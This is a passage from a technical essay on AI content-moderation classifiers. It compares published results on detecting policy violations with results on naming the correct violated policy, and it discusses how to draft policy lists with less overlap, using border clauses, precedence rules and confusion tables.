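| Asking to see guardrails or prompts | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Asking for malicious code | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Exposing sensitive data | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Requesting sensitive data | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
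| Requesting trade secrets | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Requesting business plans or financial data | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

A zero means the model never gave that policy as its whole answer to a request that violated it. Five of the six models have at least one zero. Cisneros-Velarde notes that the policies with zeros differ between models, but four of the six models scored zero on exposing sensitive data, and none scored above 0.06. On requesting sensitive data, three scored zero and the highest score was 0.16.

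The wording of the policies may explain part of this. Cisneros-Velarde describes the nine as non-overlapping, but the two policies on sensitive data both mention credentials and tokens, and a password is a credential. A request for a colleague's password arguably violates both the password policy and the policy against requesting sensitive data. The answer key accepts only one, and a model that named both would get no credit. The zeros may therefore be partly due to models reading the list more literally than its author did.

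Llama 3.1 8B, the small model with the best average, scored zero on trade secrets because it never correctly named the policy against requesting them. Overlap explains this result less easily. Cisneros-Velarde's example of a catastrophic failure is the theft of trade secrets. Each of these F1 scores is based on about a dozen violations, so the differences between 0.4 and 0.6 mean little, but a zero is harder to dismiss.

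### Several OpenAI policies at once

OpenAI's evaluation of its gpt-oss-safeguard models covers newer and stronger classifiers but gives much less detail. OpenAI included several of its policies in each prompt and scored the answers by exact match. It also used a yes-or-no question to test the models on two public datasets. One is the moderation dataset it released with a 2022 paper, and the other is ToxicChat, a collection of messages that users sent to an open-source chatbot.

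| Model | Exact match, several policies | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Subtracting 46.3 from 82.9 doesn't measure the gap, because the tests behind the two scores differ in almost every way. The exact-match test uses OpenAI's private examples, while the other two use public ones that may be easier. The policies differ too, since OpenAI's policy for ToxicChat was a short prompt adapted from some of its internal rules. The scoring also differs, because exact match gives credit for passing compliant content and F1 doesn't. OpenAI doesn't report a yes-or-no score on the private examples,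 so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the failures were missed violations, how many were false alarms and how many named the wrong policy.

OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it put in the prompt either, and how to interpret the 46.3% depends heavily on that number. If errors on different policies are independent, the exact-match rate is p^K, where p is the accuracy on each policy and K is the number of policies, so p = 0.463^(1/K).

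| Policies in the prompt | Accuracy per policy implied by 46.3% | Implied by gpt-oss-120b's 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | 93% | 89% |
| 20 | 96% | 95% |

If errors cluster on a few hard inputs, accuracy per policy could be lower for the same exact match. It couldn't be much higher, because the average error per policy is at least 53.7% divided by the number of policies. Average accuracy per policy is therefore at most about 89% for five policies and 95% for ten.

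A model that gets fewer than half of its answers entirely right may still be fairly accurate on each policy, although much of that accuracy could come from not naming irrelevant policies. OpenAI doesn't report the share of inputs that break no policy, which is the score a program would get if it never named one.

The calculation also helps explain why the models differ much more on exact match than on F1. Training gpt-oss-120b to read policies raised its exact match by 13.8 points but its F1 by about 2.5 points on each public set. With ten policies, 13.8 points of exact match would correspond to about 3 points of accuracy per policy. The improvement may have been modest everywhere and looked larger on exact match because that metric magnifies it.

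### Forty-one hate-speech policies

Mazzoni and Failla report detection and attribution on the same examples, which avoids OpenAI's problem, and use a much longer list than Cisneros-Velarde's. They tested two *System One models*, which read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice, a score or a probability instead of text. One is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The other is Laya, an open-source alternative.

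The 3,302 test sentences come from HateModerate, a dataset organised around Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. About 59% of the sentences violate a policy. For each sentence, the models had to choose either one of the policies or "no rules broken". Because they could choose only one answer, extra policy names can't lower their scores as they do in Cisneros-Velarde's test.

Given only the written policies, Jev detected 98.2% of the violations and named the correct policy for 27.6%. Laya detected 100% and named the correct policy for 10.4%. A random guess among 41 policies would be right about 2.4% of the time, so both models named policies better than chance, though Laya was not far above it.

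Jev caught 98.2% of violations, but its overall accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 71.2%, which implies that it also flagged about 68% of the acceptable sentences. All 41 policies are about hate speech, so a model that flags whatever sounds hateful will catch nearly every violation without being able to tell which policy was violated. In this respect, Facebook's list is a harder test of attribution than a list that covers unrelated topics such as passwords and malicious code.

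#### What precedents add

Mazzoni and Failla then gave the models *precedents*, earlier cases shown with their decisions. For each test sentence, they used a separate model to find the five most similar sentences in the training data and put those in the prompt. They did not use training sentences that also appeared in the test data as precedents, so a model could not look up the answer. In one version of the test, they left out the written policies and replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes.

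| Model and information given | Violations flagged | Named correctly | Acceptable sentences flagged | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, written policies | 98.2% | 27.6% | 68% | 29.4% |
| Jev, policies and precedents | 96.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 51.6% |
| Jev, precedents with coded names | 92.6% | 40.7% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Laya, written policies | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Laya, policies and precedents | 99.7% | 25.4% | 99% | 15.5% |
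| Laya, precedents with coded names | 87.1% | 26.8% | 79% | 24.6% |

(The shares of acceptable sentences flagged follow from the other published figures.)

Precedents nearly doubled the share of violations that Jev named correctly, while the share it detected fell slightly. Exact match rose 22 points, about 16 from better naming and 6 from fewer false alarms. The difference between detection accuracy and exact match shrank from 42 points to 25. Jev could distinguish many of these policies once it had seen how people had applied them, which is good evidence that much of the gap in the first row was not a fixed limit of the model.

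The gain from precedents depends on the setup. Mazzoni and Failla shortened the prompts so that Laya could read them. Jev gained 22 points of exact match with the shortened prompts and 17 with the full ones. On PluRule, a collection of Reddit comments judged against each community's rules, precedents added 5 to 12 points.

In the version with coded names, the model had no policy text or meaningful names, so it could only classify a new sentence by its resemblance to old ones marked with a certain code. This version still has the highest exact match for Jev, mainly because the model passed many more of the acceptable sentences. On violations, it named the correct policy less often than when it had the full list.

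Much of that difference may have come from having the right policy among the options, and rather little from reading how Facebook defines it. In another comparison, Mazzoni and Failla restricted Jev to the policies that appeared among the five precedents, with their ordinary names. Adding the written descriptions of those policies left the share named correctly at 44.1%. The share reached 54.3% only when they supplied the whole list and let Jev choose any of the 41 policies. The restricted version can't be right when none of the five precedents broke the relevant policy.

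#### Whether confidence reveals the errors

Jev and Laya return a confidence figure between 0 and 1 with each choice. Naming the wrong policy would do less damage if the model reported low confidence whenever it was wrong. Mazzoni and Failla checked this only for the version with coded precedents, so we can't infer from their results whether the model reports low confidence in its wrong answers when it reads the written policies.

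Jev's more confident answers were more likely to be right. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 35.5% of sentences, and 75.8% of those answers were exactly right, compared with 51.0% overall and about 37% for the rest. An operator could send answers below that cutoff to a person, but about a quarter of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

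For Laya the corresponding figure was 57%, barely better than chance. Only 5.2% of its answers reached 0.8, and 27.9% of those were right.

The same cutoff worked far better on a yes-or-no task. When Jev judged posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe, with precedents, 71.9% of its answers reached the 0.8 cutoff, and 94.3% of those were right. The comparison is loose because the posts differ from the Facebook sentences, but it suggests that an operator can't assume a cutoff that suits detection will also suit attribution.

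The study as a whole has other limitations. Mazzoni and Failla removed 175 sentences that broke more than one policy, because the models could choose only one. They tested two models of an unusual type. The sentences were also social-media statements, not requests to an AI system. A request asks for something to be done, and the policy it breaks may depend on what the user intends to do with the answer.

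### Results from newer models

No published tests appear to report both detection and attribution for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested the somewhat older GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash on Bluesky posts, but the scores Mazzoni and Failla reproduce from it cover only whether a post is safe. Three models below the frontier have results for both tasks from late 2026: Jev, AdaGuard and a classifier called Iris Content Guard.

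Feng and colleagues, who trained AdaGuard, tested it against Jev and two general-purpose models on AdaptiveSafety, their own set of 1,000 examples. Half the examples violate at least one rule, and the models are given lists of 1 to 100 rules. The share of violations for which a model names exactly the right rules can be calculated from the published accuracy, recall and exact match.

| Model | Violations flagged | Right set of names | Detection accuracy | Exact match |
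|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8% | 47% | 76.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.4% | 43% | 72.1% | 61.0% |
| Jev | 88.2% | 39% | 82.4% | 57.6% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2% | 57% | 89.5% | 77.1% |

Jev was better than GPT-5.2 at the yes-or-no question but gave the right set of broken rules for fewer violations. GPT-5.2 mostly erred by naming too many rules. It found 78% of the broken rules, but only 44% of the rules it named were broken. AdaGuard-8B did best overall, as expected, since it was trained on examples built in the same way as the test. Gemini's figures are lower because 103 of its answers were in an invalid format and counted as errors.

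On DynaBench, which other researchers built, the gap almost vanishes for some models. GPT-5.2 had a detection accuracy of 83.1% and an exact match of 82.9%, a difference of one example. It flagged 200 violations and named the right rule for 199 of them. Gemini had no gap at all. The published recall figures are consistent with every violating example breaking exactly one rule, which surely makes naming easier. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cisneros-Velarde's requests also break one policy each, and AdaGuard-8B still had a 6-point gap on DynaBench. On some lists, then, a capable model can name violated rules almost as well as it detects violations, so the wide gaps in the other tests won't necessarily carry over to a new list.

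*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) also reports a small gap. Its classifier scores each request separately for 14 categories of harm, such as fraud, privacy or chemical weapons. With the cutoff set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of 1,479 harmful requests, and for 75.3% the score for the correct category was above the cutoff. For harmful answers by an AI assistant, the figures were 93.2% and 91.5%.

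This is a much easier standard than exact match. A phishing request labelled fraud counts as a success if it scores above the cutoff for fraud, even if it also scores above the cutoff for privacy and illegal activities. Cisneros-Velarde would have put the same answer in FN*. The training also did little to discourage naming extra categories. Ovalle and colleagues avoided treating related categories as wrong answers in their labelled examples, because harms such as fraud and illegal activities often occur together.

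Even on this lenient count, the gap was wide for categories that closely resemble others. The classifier flagged 86.5% of the requests labelled as sexual content but put only 74.0% in that category. For illegal activities, the figures were 76.4% and 66.4%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute these gaps to overlap with similar categories, such as sex crimes and fraud. There was no gap for biological weapons and privacy, where the classifier put every request it flagged in the correct category.

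## Writing policies that can be told apart

Iris Content Guard easily separated biological weapons from privacy but had more trouble separating illegal activities from fraud. A better classifier might fix that, and so might a better list of policies. If two policies cover the same request and the list gives no way to choose between them, even a careful human reader has to guess which one is in the answer key.

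### How overlap produces a wrong name

The simplest case is a specific policy inside a general one. Suppose someone adds a fifth policy to the four-policy list, one that bans getting money by posing as a bank. Any request that breaks it also breaks the fraud policy. A classifier that answers "fraud" has applied the list correctly, but it scores zero if the answer key has "posing as a bank". Catch-all categories are an extreme version of this. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026), which sorts tweets about disasters, mix-ups between "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian" made up 17.8% of all errors. In *From Codebooks to VLMs* (2026), which sorts climate images from social media, 30% of the images about human rights were sorted into "other consequences".

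Two policies can also share a border without either containing the other. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small guard models on seven categories. One covers harmful medical, legal or financial advice, and another covers nonviolent crime. They differ in whether the user wants advice or instructions for a crime. Someone who asks how to split up cash deposits so that the bank won't report them seems to want both.

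Cruz Filho and colleagues break down results by category for models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and all of these models did badly on these two categories, with F1 between 0.29 and 0.42. They therefore argue that the category definitions are at fault, not the models' capacity. That's reasonable, but the small models were trained on labels that the largest one produced, so they would share its weaknesses even if the definitions were sound. The models also labelled most of the missed requests "safe" rather than placing them in a neighbouring category, so overlap between categories can't be the main reason for the low scores.

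Some policies differ only in what the user means to do. A request to put together a coworker's home address and daily routine breaks the personal data policy if the user plans to post them online, and the harassment policy if he plans to wait outside her house and threaten her. The text can be identical in both cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on synthetic prompts, including harmless ones that closely resemble a harmful prompt and differ only in intent. A guard can learn from these only where the wording reveals the intent.

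Exceptions make classification harder because they can rule out one policy and leave another in force. Suppose a user writes, "My brother asked me to recover his login code. Write to his phone company as if you were him." The brother gave permission, so the request doesn't violate the credentials policy, but it does violate the fraud policy because the message would deceive the phone company to get access. A classifier that overlooks the words "without that person's permission" in the credentials policy will wrongly name both policies, while one that applies the exception to both will allow the request.

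Precedence rules can fail in a similar way. If the list requires reviewers to file all password theft under credentials, even when it involves deceit, then "credentials" is the only right name for the bank message. A classifier that ignores this rule will label the message "fraud" or give both names.

Two policies can share vocabulary but mean different things. Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026), in *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, trained a classifier to sort Arabic user prompts into seven categories of harm. On 2,405 development prompts, which they also used to choose the final version, it made about 248 errors (90% accuracy). Its accuracy on blind test sets was 77% to 79%, so it probably makes more errors on new prompts. The most common confusion in the development set was between harming others and harming oneself, with 28 errors in one direction and 27 in the other. Both kinds of prompt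 mention weapons and injuries, and they differ mainly in who gets hurt. The system extracted such words and appended them to the prompt, but these words don't show who the target is.

Redrafting probably wouldn't help much there, since no human reader would confuse the two definitions. It might well help with bullying and harassment, which the same classifier mixed up 26 times. Both involve insults and threats, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line between them.

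### Nearly two thousand sets of Reddit rules

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built *PluRule*, a large test, from the rules of Reddit communities, which each write their own without coordination. Volunteer moderators often cite a rule when they reprimand someone, so Kachwala and colleagues matched about nine million moderator comments to the communities' rules by similarity of wording. After filtering and checking the labels, they had 13,371 violations from 1,989 communities, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages.

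They paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to. The model reads the community's description and all its rules, then picks one rule or "No rules broken" for each comment. Always picking "No rules broken" would score 50%.

Their opening example comes from a community about Santa Monica. In an argument over a hotel redevelopment, one user told another, "You must work for Dell," called him "a right wing a-hole", and said that Dell had been avoiding taxes on the hotel. The moderators cited a rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree with you. GPT-5.2 instead chose the rule "Respect other redditors" because it classified the insult as a personal attack.

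The broader rule, on respect, covers most of what the narrower one does. It prohibits personal attacks in disagreements, and accusing an opponent of being on someone's payroll is arguably a personal attack. The list doesn't specify which rule to choose when both apply. But GPT-5.2 also chose the respect rule for a bad reason. It relied on an insult about Dell, while the rule protects other users of the forum. Its reasoning left out the sentence that accused another user.

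Even with high reasoning effort and the whole discussion in view, GPT-5.2 did only moderately better than the program that never flags anything.

| GPT-5.2 on PluRule | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 57.6% |
| Violating comments given the right rule | 42.6% |
| Compliant comments passed | 72.7% |
| Accuracy on civility rules | 69% |
| Accuracy on self-promotion rules | 63% |
| Accuracy on rules requiring evidence | 47% |
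| Accuracy on relevance rules | 44% |
| Accuracy on low-effort rules | 43% |

The program behind the 50% baseline names no rules, like the do-nothing filter in Cisneros-Velarde's test. GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 42.6% of violations, while random guessing among eight or nine options would be right about 12% of the time. The results don't separate violations the model missed from those it flagged under the wrong rule, so the gap between detection accuracy and exact match could be anywhere from zero to 29 percentage points.

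Kachwala and colleagues attribute the differences between rule types to how widespread each type is. Civility and self-promotion rules appear in far more communities than any other type, so a model can enforce them without local knowledge. This explanation fits those two types, but the general pattern is weak. The rank correlation between how widespread a rule type is and how accurately a model handles it ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 across the models, and was statistically significant for only one.

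Overlap is another possible explanation. A model that falls back on the civility rule whenever someone is rude will do well when civility is the right answer and badly on narrower rules nearby, as in Santa Monica. Testing this would require counting which rules the model wrongly chose, but the published breakdowns are by type of rule, community and language. The poor results on low-effort rules are probably due to vagueness rather than overlap, because "low effort" means whatever a community's moderators decide it means.

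PluRule probably contains less overlap between rules than Reddit does. Kachwala and colleagues discarded 174,412 moderator comments that each closely resembled two or more of a community's rules, and kept 672,493. They did this to avoid ambiguous labels, but many of the discarded comments may have come from communities whose rules are hard to tell apart.

### Rules that change other rules

Each rule in the Santa Monica list at least stands alone, whereas large platforms write policies full of exceptions and conditions. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such policies. It used published policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, which experts split into 93 *atomic rules*, the smallest conditions that a reader can check separately. Of these, 37 are content rules about what a picture or text contains,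 24 are context rules about the setting, such as an audience of children, and 32 are justification rules about the purpose, such as raising awareness.

The experts also recorded 92 relations between the rules.

| Relation | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One rule cancels another's usual effect | 31 |
| Threshold | One rule makes another stricter or more lenient | 24 |
| Independent | Both rules matter and neither affects the other | 24 |
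| Gating | One rule applies only if another is satisfied | 13 |

In 30 of the 31 overrides, a justification rule overrides a content rule. When these policies allow something they normally forbid, the exception nearly always depends on why someone shared it.

Lu and colleagues gave ten models pictures with accompanying text and asked which atomic rules each case activated. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a macro-F1 of 69.3 (69.2 in the appendix), while two trained experts averaged 91.2 on a sample of the same cases. Claude scored 82.8 on content rules but only 67.4 on justification rules. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model built for moderation, had the highest content score, 83.7, but scored only 35.9 on justification. A classifier with that profile will recognise the forbidden content but miss the reason that makes it acceptable, and so name a policy that the case doesn't violate.

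The models did even worse at working out how the rules relate. For this test they were given only the policy text and its atomic rules, with no pictures. Gemini 3.1 scored highest at 64.8 and LLaVAGuard-7B scored 4.7, while the experts scored 86.7. The experts who built the benchmark also disagreed about some relations. Before a third expert settled the disputes, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about whether a clause set a condition for a rule, changed how strict it was, or cancelled it. Since trained experts differ over this, a drafter should state what each clause does rather than leave the classifier to infer it.

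### Merging, border clauses and precedence

Merging two policies means a classifier no longer has to tell them apart. Cruz Filho and colleagues merged the twelve hazards in a public standard into seven categories, partly because some had too little training data and partly because some, such as violence and weapons, share the features a classifier relies on. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* likewise recommends merging the categories that its models confuse most often.

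Whether to merge two policies depends on what the organisation does with the policy name. If bullying and harassment lead to the same warning and the same team, merging them loses nothing. But a credentials case may call for locking an account, and a fraud case for calling a bank. If those two policies were merged, the classifier would no longer separate the cases, and someone would have to open each one to do so.

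A border clause specifies which of the two policies applies, so both can be kept. The harassment policy could end, "If the user wants to publish someone's private details, use Personal data, even if the aim is to upset them." This settles a large class of cases and replaces a question about motive with one about what the user wants to do. Lu and colleagues gave their experts similar notes, such as not to count a post's purpose as part of its content. The experts' agreement on rule types was 0.75, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the notes contributed.

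A clause is useful only if the classifier uses it. In Mazzoni and Failla's test on Facebook's policies, adding written descriptions to a short list of policy names didn't change how often Jev picked the right policy. The number of possible border clauses also grows quickly, because a list of K policies has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four policies and 820 for 41. Drafters should write border clauses only for pairs that reviewers or classifiers confuse.

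When one policy lies inside another, there is no border to describe, so it works better to state which policy takes precedence. The Santa Monica moderators could add a line such as "If a specific rule and a general rule both apply, cite the specific one." An organisation could instead rank its policies by severity and name the most serious violation. Either method gives a single-label classifier one right answer, but the record no longer shows the other policy the request broke. A team counting fraud attempts would miss every one filed under credentials.

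Precedence between policies is different from an exception, though drafters can easily write one when they mean the other. "Credentials takes priority over fraud" means the bank message breaks both policies and reviewers should record the credentials violation. "The fraud policy doesn't apply to passwords" means the message breaks only the credentials policy. An organisation that records every violation will get different counts under the two rules.

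Writing out a policy's structure doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Lu and colleagues asked models whether a case contained enough information for a decision, first with the policy text alone and then with the atomic rules and their relations spelled out. The added structure raised Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 by 3.4 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. The largest gain for any model was 5.5 points. These mixed results are a reason to measure the effect of a redraft before relying on it, although the test didn't involve naming policies.

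### Observable attributes and fixed logic

A more radical approach is to stop asking the classifier about policies. Song and colleagues describe each image with 53 yes-or-no *attributes*, such as whether it contains real graphic violence or a combat sport. An attribute is a fact about the picture and carries no verdict. Policies are then fixed formulas over the attributes. One part of their violence policy for general social media reads, in effect:

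block if real graphic violence AND NOT news or history AND NOT combat sport.

The policy for schools and children blocks combat sports outright. An ordinary photo of a boxing match therefore fails under this policy but passes under the other, although its attributes are the same. If a label looks wrong, a reviewer can trace it to either a misread attribute or a badly written formula.

Applying the same method to part of the four-policy list requires four attributes. The credentials policy becomes "seeks a credential AND NOT permission", and the fraud policy becomes "deceives someone AND aims at money, goods or access". In the third request in the table, a user asks how to read the passwords saved on a roommate's laptop while she is out.

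| | Bank message | Brother's login code | Roommate's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks someone's password, code or key | yes | yes | yes |
| Has that person's permission | no | yes | no |
| Deceives someone | yes | yes | no |
| Aims at money, goods or access | yes | yes | yes |
| **Credentials policy** | broken | not broken | broken |
| **Fraud policy** | broken | broken | not broken |

The drafter can see the overlap from the formulas before anyone tests a classifier. A request breaks both policies exactly when it seeks a credential without permission, deceives someone, and aims at money, goods or access. Since a password nearly always gives access, the overlap amounts to stealing credentials by deceit. The drafter can then deliberately decide how to handle that case.

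Song and colleagues' attributes were fairly easy to agree on. Three models labelled 8,973 images and were unanimous on 97.5% of the 475,569 decisions. But most attributes are absent from most images, which makes agreement easy, and models can all make the same mistake. People who judged test images under the written policies, without seeing the computed labels, matched those labels 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

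The results of Song and colleagues don't test this design in operation. They used the formulas to produce training and test labels, but the finished guard, PolicyShiftGuard, reads the policies as ordinary text and answers directly, without listing any attributes. Its 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0 on policies it hadn't seen. When they removed the part of the training that uses matched examples to contrast a policy blocking an image with one allowing it, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

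Text requests are also less suited to the method than pictures. A model can see whether a photo shows a boxing ring, but it has only the user's word that they have permission. Errors on a policy's separate attributes also add up, just as errors on separate policies do. The method suits policies about content, such as the one against executable code, much better than policies about purpose.

### Few broad policies or many narrow ones

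All of these repairs get harder as the list grows, and a list can get long. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. With GPT-4o's help, they extracted over 1,000 rules and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories.

They argue for this much detail because a broad label hides important differences. For example, a privacy violation on social media has little in common with one in a human resources department. Rule-level labels also show which rule a guard fails on, so developers can fix the failure. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that a model told to write synthetic training examples of a broad harm tends to produce a few typical ones, while narrow subcategories force it to cover the rest. Narrow labels are also easier to convert to another organisation's list, because phishing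 and investment scams can be merged into fraud later, while splitting requests labelled "fraud" requires reading them again.

However, narrower policies give a classifier more similar categories to confuse. With 400 categories there are 79,800 possible pairs, and even forty test requests per category would mean writing and labelling 16,000 requests. Each category also tends to have fewer training examples. Cruz Filho and colleagues had roughly 97,000 prompts and only seven categories, but found only about 1,300 prompts about self-harm.

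GuardSet-X doesn't show whether a classifier can tell that many categories apart, because Kang and colleagues tested whether 19 guard models flagged unsafe content, not whether they named the right category. Any one operator would also need fewer categories. Spread evenly over eight domains, the total comes to about 50 categories per domain, or 1,225 pairs. That's still a lot, but the two categories in most pairs will have nothing in common.

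*SingGuard* (2026) takes a middle course with a layered list of 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific types of risk. If the classifier picks the wrong type within the right category, the case can still reach the right team. This helps only if the drafter groups easily confused policies together. For example, credentials and fraud could share a heading such as "theft and deception", so that confusing them would do limited damage.

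People argue for narrow policies mostly because they help with keeping records and diagnosing faults, and for broad ones mostly because they help with naming the violated policy correctly. A layered list partly satisfies both aims. It makes sense to write narrow rules and group them, but to require the classifier to distinguish between rules in a group only where the organisation would act on the difference.

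### Finding the overlap before launch

Drafters are poor judges of their own wording because they know what they meant. They can check it with a *confusion table*, in which each row is a correct answer, each column is an answer the classifier gave, and each cell counts the requests with that combination.

To make one for the four-policy list, the drafter could collect forty requests that break each policy and no other, plus forty compliant ones. Requests that break several policies need separate treatment. Many of the forty for each policy should come close to breaking a neighbouring one, because easy requests will not reveal any confusion between policies. The classifier labels each request with one policy name or "none". The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

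| Correct answer | Credentials | Fraud | Harassment | Personal data | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 22 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Fraud | 2 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harassment | 0 | 1 | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| Personal data | 1 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 30 |

The classifier flagged 150 of the 160 violations but named the right policy for only 114, or 71% of the total. It confused credentials with fraud 15 times and harassment with personal data 15 times, which accounts for 30 of the 36 wrong names. Only these two of the six pairs of policies need work.

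The two problem pairs have different patterns. The classifier called 13 credentials requests fraud and made the opposite mistake only twice. If both mistakes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the classifier is applying the fraud policy to cases that belong under the credentials policy, as happens when one policy is general and the other specific. The drafter should read the 13 requests. Perhaps most are like the roommate's laptop, where the user acts in secret but deceives nobody, and the classifier chose fraud because that policy contains the word "access". Deleting that word, or defining deception as getting someone to believe something false, might fix the problem.

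The errors between harassment and personal data are split almost evenly, with 7 in one direction and 8 in the other. Neither policy is absorbing the other's requests, so the likely problem is that the list doesn't define the border between them, which calls for a border clause. Errors in the last column suggest a different problem, such as a policy that is too narrow or an exception that the classifier applies too broadly.

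Sometimes a classifier's errors on one category are spread over many others. In Fetouh and colleagues' results, the classifier put 28 prompts about harming others under self-harm and 18 each under bullying, fraud and harassment. Another passage in the paper gives the errors in the opposite direction, but only this direction fits the published recall figures. Border clauses with all four neighbours would be clumsy, so a category like this probably needs a clearer definition of its own.

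The table also shows the effect of merging policies. Combining credentials and fraud would correct 15 wrong names and raise the share named correctly from 71% to 81%. Combining harassment and personal data as well would raise it to 90%. Combining all four would give 94%, which is the detection rate. Merging can only raise this score, because it counts some errors as correct and creates no new errors, so a higher score after a merger is not evidence that the new list of policies is better.

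Before rewriting the policies, the drafter should have two people label the same requests independently and make a second table from their answers. If the labelers also confuse harassment with personal data, the wording is at fault. If they agree and only the classifier gets it wrong, as would probably happen with harming others and harming oneself, new wording may do little, and the classifier needs examples or a replacement. The next test needs new requests, because a clause written to fix 13 particular errors will almost certainly fix those 13, whether or not it helps with other requests.

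## Requests that break several policies at once

Requests that break several policies, which the confusion table left out, come in two kinds that look the same in a classifier's output.

The bank message is a single act, which the credentials and fraud policies describe from different sides. A fourth request contains two separate harms.

- **The two texts.** "Write a text that looks like it comes from my ex's bank, so that she replies with her password. Then write one threatening to smash her windows."

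An easy check is to split the request. The threat would break the harassment policy if the user sent it alone, and the phishing text would still break the other two policies. The bank message can't be split this way, because the deception and the password are part of the same text.

One policy name may be enough for the bank message, because refusing the act deals with both policies, and filing it under both counts one attempt twice in the monthly totals. The two texts need at least two names. If the record lists only "credentials", somebody may lock the ex's account while nobody looks at the threat. But even a single act should get two names if each would prompt a different response.

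A multi-label classifier can't make this distinction for the operator. It should return "credentials, fraud" for the bank message, and also for a single request that asks how to guess a colleague's password and for an unrelated fake charity appeal. For the same reason, the number of policies named is a poor measure of how much harm a user intends.

### Twelve policies and 1,400 texts

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on texts, most of which break several policies. The part of its benchmark on co-occurring violations has 1,400 items, 420 safe and 980 unsafe. The prompt contains one-line definitions of twelve policies and a note that a text may violate none, one or many.

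| Policies broken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 420 | 187 | 681 | 96 | 13 | 3 |

Of the 980 unsafe items, 793 (81%) break at least two policies. Some policies are broken far more often than others. Insult applies to 575 items and race or nationality to 339, while disability applies to 40, age to 38 and drug abuse to 34.

Besides micro-F1 and macro-F1, Dong and colleagues report *coverage*. For each violating item, they take the share of the broken policies that the model named, and then average over the violating items:

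coverage = average of (broken policies named / policies broken).

The classifier from the first worked example named harassment for the coworker insults, which scores 1/1, and "fraud, personal data" for the bank message, which scores 1/2. Its coverage is therefore 75%. The wrong name, "personal data", does not lower its coverage. A program that named all twelve policies for every text would have a coverage of 100%, so coverage means little without F1.

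| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 86% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.78 | 0.55 | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.54 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.52 | 75% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 80% |

These models are all well behind the current frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1 and 0.54 on macro-F1.

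Coverage can be compared with that of a flawless single-label classifier, which names exactly one correct policy for every violating item. On these 980 items, such a classifier would have 57% coverage and a micro-F1 of 0.68. Kimi K2 is not far above that baseline. Assuming each model named at least one correct policy for every violating item, Kimi K2 found only about 15% of the remaining correct policies, Claude Sonnet 4 about 55% and DeepSeek-v3.1 about 67%.

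Qwen3-30B-A3B nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4 in coverage but had a much lower micro-F1, so it named more policies incorrectly. If we treat coverage as a rough stand-in for recall, about 62% of the policies Qwen named were correct, compared with 86% for Claude.

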